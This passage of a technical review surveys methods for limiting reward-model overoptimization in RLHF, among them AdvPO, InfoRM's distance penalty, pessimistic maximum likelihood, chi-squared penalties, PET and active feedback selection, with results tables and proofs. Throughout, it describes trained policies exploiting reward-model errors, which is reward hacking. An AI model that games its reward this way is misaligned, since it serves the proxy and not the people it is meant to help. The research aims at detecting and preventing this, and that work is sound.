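AdvPO is usually less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose the weight of one feature is completely unknown, the policy's responses have feature values of +1 and −1 equally often, and the reference responses have a value of 0. Each of the policy's responses might have an uncertainty of 1, so separate penalties would average 1. But any weight that makes one response worse makes the other better by the same amount, so the policy's average reward doesn't depend on the weight and AdvPO applies no penalty.

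In Lavaland, by contrast, separate worst cases worked better than a single one, possibly because the robot sampled too few rewards. AdvPO calculates the worst weights with a formula instead of drawing samples, so it doesn't have this problem.

Pessimism needs a reference point, which the reference responses provide. A policy whose average features match theirs has no penalty, so a policy whose reward is uncertain tends to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues compared AdvPO with other methods on helpful and harmless conversation and on Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 and human labellers as judges. The table shows how often AdvPO's response was better or worse, and the rest were ties.

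| Opponent | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0% – 20.0% | 75% – 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% – 25.0% | 55% – 39% |
| Last-layer penalty on each response | 36.0% – 24.5% | 67% – 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0% – 30.5% | 77% – 20% |
| Five adapters | 65.5% – 19.0% | 84% – 16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% – 30.5% | 74% – 17% |

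On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage seems to come from the reference responses. Ordinary PPO came much closer to AdvPO when it used them, and AdvPO did much worse without them. The comparison with the ensemble also mixes the effect of the method with that of model size, because AdvPO had a 7-billion-parameter reward model while each ensemble member was less than half as large. The adapters did worse than ordinary PPO against the same opponent, which is hard to reconcile with Zhai and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the adapter method and reported the better one for each dataset, but their adapters may still have been poorly tuned.

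M can also understate uncertainty about features that the training responses share, because it adds up the features of individual responses, whereas H adds up the differences within each pair. In the example with length and politeness, all 200 responses were polite, so politeness counts as familiar under M. If a policy becomes one unit less polite than the references, its uncertainty is only about 0.1 with M but 1 with H. The estimate from H is more accurate because the comparisons contained no evidence about the value of politeness.

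### When the spread comes from people

Some reward models return a distribution of rewards instead of one number. *RewardUQ* describes a group of them, including models by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) and Lou and colleagues (2025), that predict a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response. If the rewards of two responses are independent and normally distributed, the probability that a person prefers the first is

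P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the probability is about 76%. The variances let the model represent a response that divides people, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't do with a single score.

But this spread is aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose half of all users value a blunt answer at +2 and the other half at −2, while everyone values a bland answer at 0. Both answers have a mean value of 0, but the blunt one has a standard deviation of 2. Collecting ratings from a million more people would leave it at 2. The members of an ensemble trained on all those ratings could still all predict means very close to 0.

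Penalizing this spread makes the policy choose the bland answer. A developer might want that to protect users who would dislike the blunt one, but this is a decision about how to weigh different people's preferences. It gives no particular protection against errors in the reward model. For a response unlike anything in the data, the predicted variance is also an extrapolation, and nothing in this kind of training makes it large.

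Predicted noise can be a useful warning, as it was in MOPO, but there is no general reason to expect people to disagree most where a reward model has the least training data. A developer who wants to estimate both kinds of uncertainty can train several models that each predict a mean and a variance, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did, and penalize only the disagreement between the means.

### Distance from familiar responses

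A more direct way to detect unfamiliar responses is to measure their distance from familiar ones. This could reveal a mistake that every member of an ensemble would make, if the response causing it is unusual.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance inside a reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each response, with some random noise, into a short list of numbers s and calculates the reward from s. The training objective favors correct predictions of people's choices and penalizes the information that s retains about the response, with the aim of discarding details that don't help predict preferences.

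The developer then collects responses from the starting policy and calculates the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of their compressed forms. The distance of a new response is

D = √((s − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − m))

and the policy trains on r − γD, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula resembles the one for the last layer, but it measures how unusual a response is for the starting policy, whatever the preference data cover. Each direction counts in proportion to how little the starting responses vary in it. A shift of 0.5 adds a distance of 5 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.1, and only 0.5 where it is 1.

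This penalty is closer to a KL penalty than to an ensemble, because both penalties hold the policy near its starting point. A KL penalty applies to any change in word probabilities, while this one lets the policy reword an answer if the compressed form stays similar. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the trained policies' responses that GPT-4 classed as exploiting the reward model were far from the starting responses, while their other responses were not. Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in ordinary reward models, so a developer probably can't add the penalty to an existing ordinary model.

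The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty. It shows how often GPT-4 judged the policy's response better than an opponent's and how often it judged it worse.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% – 10.9% | 65.8% – 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% – 9.6% | 42.8% – 16.1% |
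| Ensemble, average score | 50.9% – 13.6% | 57.2% – 10.5% |
| Ensemble, minimum score | 45.5% – 16.7% | 51.3% – 14.9% |
| WARM | 61.8% – 10.6% | 59.2% – 9.9% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28.2% – 24.2% | 39.2% – 16.3% |

The last row shows the effect of the penalty alone, which was small for helpfulness and larger for harmlessness. On harmlessness, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was harder to beat than either ensemble. WARM was weaker than both ensembles on both tests, and Miao and colleagues found the same with three other language models. This conflicts with Ramé and colleagues' results, although researchers who use WARM only as a baseline may not have found its best settings.

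Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure familiarity by how well a small network can predict a reward model's features. They call their method caution, because it reverses the "curiosity" methods that encourage exploration in reinforcement learning by rewarding a system for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors. The developer freezes the reward model and trains the small network to reproduce its features on typical responses from the policy. No preference labels are necessary. For a new response, the score is

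r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The prediction error should be small for responses like those in training and large for others. Yu and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and questions with known answers. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

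| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses at large n. But on the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward and chose the most familiar response. The reward model apparently made the choices worse on those tests, and subtracting a penalty from its misleading score only partly corrected the problem.

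Familiarity may have helped partly by favouring correctly formatted answers. In one of the paper's examples, the response the reward model scored highest was long, wrong and missing the required final line, while the response with the best combined score was short, correct and properly laid out. Correct layout is typical of familiar responses, and it also makes a good answer more likely to be marked correct. Familiarity would be less useful for open-ended writing, where an unusual answer may be best.

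The predictor must also be limited in size. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately but led to slightly worse choices, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well. Predicting a random network's features, as some curiosity methods do, worked much worse than predicting the reward model's. At n = 512, the best accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's features.

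Distance measures can miss changes in how often a policy does something. For example, the policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained came to write lists much more often. A list is an ordinary response, so a penalty computed separately for each response might be low for every list. Best-of-n is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, which could train a policy to produce bad responses whose features the small network happens to predict well.

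### A comparison of the substitutes

*RewardUQ* compared four of the methods that need less compute than a full ensemble, testing them under the same conditions: several small heads on fixed features, several adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network's final features several times and measures how much the reward varies. The study used three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested the reward models on RewardBench.

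The Bayesian last layer had the highest score in most settings, but using several heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the features fixed did much better when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout did better than these methods when training started from a general language model, because they can change the features during training. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence.

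These rankings depend on how the study scored uncertainty. It gave each response a range of rewards, r ± βu, and called a prediction confident if the ranges of the two responses did not overlap. With T for the number of correct predictions and F for the number of wrong ones, the score was

(confident and correct) / (T + 0.2F) − (confident and wrong) / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a reward model judges 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 40 of its correct judgments and 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.34. If it is confident about all 100 pairs, it scores 0.40, even though its uncertainty estimate is useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. With a coefficient of 0 instead of 0.2, the scores would be 0.25 and 0. The study required reasonable calibration when it chose each method's settings, but a high rank may still reflect accuracy more than a useful estimate of uncertainty.

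The study also did not train any policies with these estimates, because the researchers wanted to judge the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. RewardBench's responses were not optimized against the reward models being tested, so they are unlikely to include the responses that such optimization would find. Coste and colleagues' results with single reward models showed that success on ordinary comparisons can be a poor guide to how well a reward model judges optimized responses.

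## What does pessimism guarantee, and what does it cost?

Many of the methods described so far estimate a reward and its uncertainty u, then subtract a multiple of u from the reward estimate. If u is reliable, a four-line proof gives a lower bound on how well the resulting policy performs.

Write q for a response's true reward, r for its estimated reward, and E_π for the average over policy π's responses. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than u, so that |r − q| ≤ u for every response, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes the average of r − u. Then, for any comparison policy π,

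E_π̂[q] ≥ E_π̂[r − u], because r overrates no response by more than u

E_π̂[r − u] ≥ E_π[r − u], because π̂ maximizes r − u

E_π[r − u] ≥ E_π[q − 2u], because r underrates no response by more than u

so E_π̂[q] ≥ E_π[q] − 2E_π[u]

The pessimistic policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the comparison policy's average uncertainty. The guarantee for MOPO in offline reinforcement learning has the same form.

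Without the penalty, the same steps bound the shortfall by E_π[u] + E_π̂[u]. The extra term, E_π̂[u], is the expected uncertainty of the learned policy's responses, which optimization tends to increase as it finds responses that the reward model overrates. Subtracting u removes this term from the bound.

The guarantee is useful only if the data cover good behaviour. Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while an unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 4. After the penalty they score 1.8 and 1, so the policy gives the familiar response. The guarantee ensures that this policy is at most 0.4 worse than always giving the familiar response, but only that it is at most 8 worse than always giving the unfamiliar one, whose true reward could be as high as 9.

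The largest possible shortfall also depends on the size of the penalty. If the developer subtracts ku instead of u, the shortfall is at most (1 + k)E_π[u] when k is at least 1. Doubling a correct penalty therefore raises this limit from two to three times the comparison policy's uncertainty. If k is below 1, the limit increases by (1 − k)E_π̂[u], so it again depends on the learned policy's uncertainty.

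### When u is too small

An ensemble's disagreement doesn't satisfy the proof's condition if the members share an error. Suppose a response is worth 1, but five reward models all score it at about 4, with a spread of 0.5. Subtracting the spread leaves 3.5, so the pessimistic policy prefers this response to a familiar one that is really worth 3. If the shared error adds up to c to the error that u covers, the guarantee weakens to

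E_π̂[q] ≥ E_π[q] − 2E_π[u] − E_π[c] − E_π̂[c]

The last term is again an error in the learned policy's responses, and no penalty limits it. Subtracting six times the spread would be enough for this response, but no multiple would be enough if all five models gave it the same score.

Hahami and colleagues say their variance penalty helps only if the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty. They recommend training reward models on how confident the annotators were, because the usual labels don't distinguish a 51% preference from a 99% preference. This could improve calibration, but it would not reveal a bias that all the annotators share.

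### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive an uncertainty bound from the comparisons themselves. Like the last-layer methods, theirs assumes that the true reward is θᵀz, with known features z and unknown weights θ. Write θ̂ for the weights that ordinary training finds. Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the true weights satisfy

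√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f

Here Σ is the average of (z₁ − z₀)(z₁ − z₀)ᵀ over the comparisons, z₁ and z₀ are the features of the two responses, and λ is a small constant. With d features and n comparisons, f shrinks roughly like √(d/n). Pessimistic maximum likelihood values each policy at the lowest reward that any weights in this region would give it:

θ̂ᵀg − f · √(gᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹g)

where g is the policy's average features minus a reference vector v. AdvPO later used a formula of the same kind. The four-line proof carries over because the true weights lie in the region, so the lowest value can't be above the true one. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this one's worst case by more than a constant factor.

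Their example of the difference pessimism makes has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the other is between responses 2 and 3. People should prefer response 3 in that comparison, but there is about a 27% chance that they will choose response 2. The table shows what happens if they do, with 10,000 comparisons, f = 0.03 and a correct estimate of the second weight.

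| Response | Features | True reward | Plain estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Only one comparison bears on the first feature, and it favoured the worse response, so ordinary training makes that feature's weight as large as its limits allow. The plain estimate then favours response 1, whose reward is 1 lower than the best response's. More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 don't correct this, so the plain estimate's expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however many are collected. The pessimistic method chooses response 4, the best one.

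Nobody compared response 4 with anything, but its penalty is small because it differs from response 3 in the same way that response 1 differs from response 2, and the data include thousands of comparisons of that difference. Under the linear assumption, the data can therefore cover a response that no labeller has seen.

The result also depends on the reference vector. The table uses v = 0, which makes response 3 the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which here are those of response 2, because it appears in every comparison. With response 2 as the reference, response 1 has a pessimistic value of 0.07, response 2 has 0, and responses 3 and 4 fall below −4. The method then chooses response 1, and would do so even if the single comparison had come out correctly. The theorem still holds, since with this reference it allows a shortfall of up to 6.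 Pessimism succeeds where the plain estimate fails if the best response differs from the reference only in ways that the comparisons have measured well.

The theoretical value of f also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because a response wins nearly every comparison whether its reward is higher by 5 or by 10. The method can't be applied directly when the reward is a full neural network. For that case, Zhu and colleagues mention the penalty InstructGPT's developers used to keep the policy close to its starting point, and say their analysis gives a rationale for it.

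### Distance and doubt

A KL penalty grows with distance from the starting policy, whether or not the reward is uncertain. Suppose two responses each have a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, and labellers have judged hundreds of responses like one of them and none like the other. The penalty for raising either to 1 in 10 is the same. There is also no penalty for leaving a common response's probability unchanged, even if the reward model misjudges that response. Distance is a better guide to uncertainty when the reward model's training comparisons used the starting policy's own responses, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

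Dai and colleagues compared KL penalties of several strengths with their own method, which lowers the value only of tokens that are nearly absent from the reward model's training data. Under the KL penalties, the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas under their method it kept rising at much larger divergences. They argue that a policy's KL divergence does not determine whether the reward model can judge it accurately, so a penalty strict enough to exclude the policies that the model misjudges also excludes good ones.

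### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can also be too weak. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxy rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. It proves that, with such rewards, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward has light tails, policies that close to the starting policy can earn barely more true reward than it does.

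Their construction takes all the responses that score above some high value t, raises their total probability to 10/t, and lowers the probability of all other responses in proportion. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, whatever the value of t. The next table shows the KL divergence when the initial probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

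| t | New probability of a reward above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain for a smaller and smaller penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme responses, whereas the penalty stays at about 10 with the light tail.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward q without limit if q has no upper limit and the error e is light-tailed and independent of q. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp((q + e)/β), which equals exp(q/β) · exp(e/β). Because e is independent of q, the factor containing e doesn't change how strongly the policy favours good responses.

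Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. On random text, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, but the larger model's were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so they found no sign of the catastrophic case in these reward models.

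If reward models have light tails and policies still overoptimize, the reward models' errors probably depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than 1 from the average, but its errors have a variance of 4 for responses within 1 of it. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the extremely high scores go to mediocre responses with large errors, so even the strictest selection by score can't raise the average true reward much above 1.

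The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but can distort the goal when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are. The four-line guarantee needs no assumption about tails, because a penalty that bounds the error is large wherever the error is extreme.

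### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a different measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π₀ over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1

This ratio is directly related to reward error. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for any policy,

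E_π|r − q| ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀))

The right-hand side bounds the error for the policy as a whole, so it can replace the average of u in the four-line proof.

If a response has a starting probability of one in a million, the reward model could overrate it by 100 and ε would still be 0.1. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time gets 1 unit of false reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the chi-squared bound on the error is about 1.0, almost exactly the false reward.

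The two penalties also lead to different policies. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy's ratio π/π₀ is proportional to exp(r/β). With a chi-squared penalty, it is

π(y)/π₀(y) = max{0, (r(y) − b)/(2β)}

where the constant b makes the probabilities add up to one. If β is 1 and the reward model overrates a rare response by 10, the KL-penalized policy makes it about 22,000 times as likely as it should, while the chi-squared penalty adds only 5 to the ratio. A chi-squared penalty also prevents the catastrophic case when the error has a finite variance. In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100t, so it rises from 10,000 to 100 million as the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

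Huang and colleagues built the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons by treating β · log(π/π₀) as the reward. Their version, χPO, uses β · (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)) instead, a one-line change to the code. They proved that χPO's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Without pessimism, the shortfall typically depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy that training could choose.

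This stronger guarantee made little difference in a comparison by Xu and colleagues. χPO's summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time in a judge model's comparisons, against 38.8% for DPO's. On a task of continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, χPO scored 92.8% and DPO 95.0%. Xu and colleagues had to write their own version of χPO, so these results may understate how well it can perform.

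*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same penalty when selecting responses, with no further training. Its algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws many responses, as best-of-n does, then accepts or rejects them at random so that the final choice approximately follows the chi-squared formula above. Drawing more responses improves this approximation, but beyond some point it no longer raises the proxy score. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism rose and levelled off.

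Huang and colleagues also proved that every such method falls short by at least ¼ · ε · √C in some cases, where C is the comparison policy's average ratio π/π₀. The four-line argument gives a maximum shortfall of 2 · ε · √C for the ideal chi-squared method, so more computation or a cleverer selection rule could reduce the worst case by at most a factor of eight. Improving it further would take a better reward model, or a starting policy that gives good responses more often.

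The chi-squared guarantee doesn't require an ensemble, and ε includes errors that every ensemble member would share. But developers can't measure ε because they never observe the true reward, so they have to choose the penalty's weight some other way. Like a KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty also grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so it discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy even if the reward model judges them accurately.

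### Lowering the scores a policy would exploit

Xu and colleagues' method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), changes the reward model and leaves the policy free to move. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from the starting policy and select the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Draw another response from a reference policy, which learned to imitate the responses in the dataset.
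3. Adjust the reward model to lower the selected response's score relative to the reference response's, while still predicting people's choices.

The adjustment reduces the sum

(selected response's score − reference response's score) + β · (loss on human comparisons)

Once the selected response's score falls, a different response may be selected in the next round, and training lowers its score too. A score stays high if the comparisons support it, because lowering it would make the reward model's predictions worse. PET thus searches for the least favourable reward model that still fits the data, much as Zhu and colleagues search a region of weights, but it works with a full neural network. Like their method, it is vulnerable to biased labels. If people chose longer summaries because they looked more thorough, a high score for length fits the data, and PET is unlikely to lower it.

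Xu and colleagues trained policies on Reddit summaries with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

The policy trained with the pessimistic reward model did better without the KL penalty. It moved about twelve times as far from the reference policy as the policy trained in the usual way and did at least as well, so a large divergence is not always harmful.

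The judge preferred the pessimistic policy's summaries to those produced using the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty 57.2% of the time, but to DPO's only 50.1%. PET also raised the best-of-n win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16 and from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128. The win rate with the ordinary reward model did not decline over this range, so PET seems to have improved the choices even before overoptimization set in. Because n was limited to 64 during training, PET may miss errors that only a much larger search would find.

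### The price of caution

Pessimism limits the worst case but can lower the average reward. Suppose the true reward of the unfamiliar response in the first example is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9. Its average is 5, so a policy that always gives the familiar response loses 3 on average. That loss is real only if 5 is a fair estimate. The estimate is often too high for responses that optimization selects, so part of the apparent loss is reward the policy would not have received anyway.

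Some experiments measure how much excessive caution hurts performance. Xu and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate by 4.8 percentage points. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, choosing summaries by an ensemble's minimum did 1.7 points worse than choosing them by its average. The ensemble in Dai and colleagues' GPT-4o comparison also did much worse than their own method, though not necessarily because it was too cautious.

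Dai and colleagues argue that general penalties also lower the scores of familiar responses, and so can change which familiar responses the policy prefers. Their method leaves the value of familiar tokens unchanged once the policy has stopped using unfamiliar ones. In theory it converges to the best policy that uses only familiar tokens, so it will not find the best answer if that answer needs an unfamiliar one.

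Combining several safeguards can also penalize the same uncertainty more than once, as the KL penalty apparently did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports more reward hacking in later online training after more conservative offline training, but the study covered only three settings, and its measurements gave little support to the proposed explanation.

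Held-out comparisons are little help in choosing how cautious to be. A developer could double the penalty and see almost no change in accuracy, even if the policy had stopped giving its best answers.

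## When is it better to ask for feedback than to hold back?

A cautious system learns nothing about the unfamiliar options it avoids, so it keeps avoiding them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer questions would matter more than caution.

In the earlier choice between a known and an unknown route, the cautious robot earns 2 and one that first learns the true reward earns 6 on average, so asking is better than caution if asking reduces the reward by less than 4. Unreliable answers are worth less. If the designer is right 80% of the time, a robot that acts on her answer earns 4.6 on average. If she is right less than about 57% of the time, a robot that maximizes expected reward should ignore her, because the unknown route has the higher expected reward whichever answer she gives. Caution is still necessary when the robot has no time to ask or when nobody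 can judge the options.

### Questions about proxy rewards

Mindermann and colleagues extended inverse reward design to active inverse reward design, in which the designer answers a series of questions. For each question, the designer chooses the best of a few proxy rewards, and the robot then updates its distribution over true rewards.

"Active Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a system that books flights for Alice. Using the reward function she wrote, it buys a nonstop daytime flight for $7, which is what she wants. She would also pay $3 extra to avoid flying overnight, but she forgot to include this, and the $7 flight gives no evidence of it. The algorithm therefore asks her to choose between two proxy reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Alice would rather have the $7 flight than either, but by choosing the $8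 one she reveals that she dislikes overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which behaviour is best in training, while asking the designer to compare proxies also reveals how she ranks the other behaviours.

The algorithm looks for the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over candidate rewards of H(answer, if that candidate is true)

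H is entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. If Alice would certainly give one answer under the first and the opposite answer under the second, the information gain is 1 bit. If she would be indifferent under both, her answer is just as hard to predict, but the information gain is zero. ReQueST's measure of disagreement is the same information gain, with networks in place of candidate rewards.

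Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on flight booking and a small navigation task. Offering the designers a small set of proxies led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even with randomly chosen questions. Choosing questions for their information gain improved the results substantially.

However, all the questions concerned a single training environment, so, as with ordinary inverse reward design, the answers provided no information about features missing from it. Liampas addressed this by asking about environments the robot encounters in use. His method collects these environments in batches, chooses one question for each round, and has the designer answer it separately for every environment in the batch. The robot plans cautiously while it is still learning.

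In simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, this version identified the true reward exactly after one to six questions. The original method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions but never identified the reward exactly. The designer's effort fell by less than these figures suggest, because one question about ten environments takes ten answers and six questions about five environments take thirty. Liampas also chose questions in a way that takes less computation than the best one available for the original method. When each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen, about 40 answers were enough.

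The cautious planner earned much less than an ordinary planner could have earned with the true reward, but only while the robot was unsure. This loss disappeared around the time the answers made the ordinary planner's choices optimal too. In these simulations, caution was useful as a temporary measure while the robot waited for answers.

### Choosing which responses people compare

For language models, the equivalent question is which of two responses is better. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, but later experiments found that it greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed.

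In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) drew 100 new responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and chose two for a simulated rater to compare. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro. Ten small heads on Gemini Nano's features learned from the rater's choices. To measure progress, the researchers used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 responses and recorded how often the rater preferred it to an ordinary response.

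Their most successful rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then draws a head at random again to choose the second response, repeating the second draw if the two responses are the same. With this rule, about 3,000 comparisons were enough to match the performance reached with 30,000 randomly chosen pairs.

They also tried choosing the pair for which the heads' predictions varied most. This worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Suppose every head ranks two responses among the worst of the hundred, but the heads disagree about which is worse. The variance rule may pick that pair, although the answer won't affect which response the system gives. Double Thompson sampling would normally skip both, because no head ranks either of them first.

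Under this rule, uncertainty makes a response more likely to be chosen, since a response that might be excellent is worth asking about. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise treats optimism as a natural way to choose responses when a system can keep collecting preferences. Hahami and colleagues' formula has an optimistic version, which suits collecting labels, and a cautious one, which suits the final stage of training. Overrating a response while collecting labels wastes one comparison, and the label helps correct the mistake, but overrating it in the final stage could mean giving it to every user.

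In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and updated it after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses from the current policy and chose the pair on which 100 small heads disagreed most. Each head included a fixed random function of the kind Osband and colleagues proposed. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained in the usual way on 200,000.

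Only part of this tenfold saving came from uncertainty. Continual updating with randomly chosen pairs also beat the usual method, which collected all its comparisons on the starting policy's responses. Choosing pairs by disagreement improved the results further, though Asghari and colleagues show this only as curves. They also predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The variance rule may have worked better here than in the earlier experiment because an improving policy produces fewer poor responses to waste comparisons on.

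Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used real human labels from a fixed pool of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their ensemble consisted of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Choosing comparisons by disagreement alone again did no better on Reddit posts than choosing at random. They argue that this is because labelling happens in batches. If the ensemble disagrees about one pair of summaries of a post, it probably disagrees about other pairs for the same post. One label might resolve most of these disagreements, but the algorithm chooses the whole batch before seeing any of its labels. In the batches chosen by disagreement, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct.

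One way to avoid repeatedly choosing the same prompts for labeling is to add a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. In tests, nearly every prompt in a batch was then different, and the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict choices between Reddit summaries equally well. It needed 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training pool.

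### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Labels | Candidates | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Human | Fixed pool | None |
| Melo and colleagues, disagreement only | Human | Fixed pool | None on Reddit |
| Melo and colleagues, with varied prompts | Human | Fixed pool | 33% on Reddit, 68% on news |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated | 100 new responses per prompt | About 90% |
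| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated | 16 new responses per prompt | Over 90%, partly from continual updating |

Better uncertainty estimates are probably not the main reason for the difference. Melo and colleagues used small networks on frozen features and found that disagreement alone saved no feedback. Dwaracherla and colleagues also used small networks on frozen features, but their ensemble saved a great deal. Disagreement alone did no better with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Repeated prompts explain part of the failure, but perhaps less of it for Gleave and Irving, who took one comparison from each random group of 16 and so already spread their choices across the pool.

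Generating new responses gives the algorithm far more pairs to choose from. For a single prompt, 100 responses form 4,950 possible pairs and 16 form 120, while a fixed pool contains only the pairs already assembled. The fixed-pool experiments also tested how well the reward model predicted ordinary choices, whereas the experiments with new responses tested the quality of the system's final responses. The difference matters because a comparison between two excellent responses may hardly affect average accuracy but still help the system find the best response.

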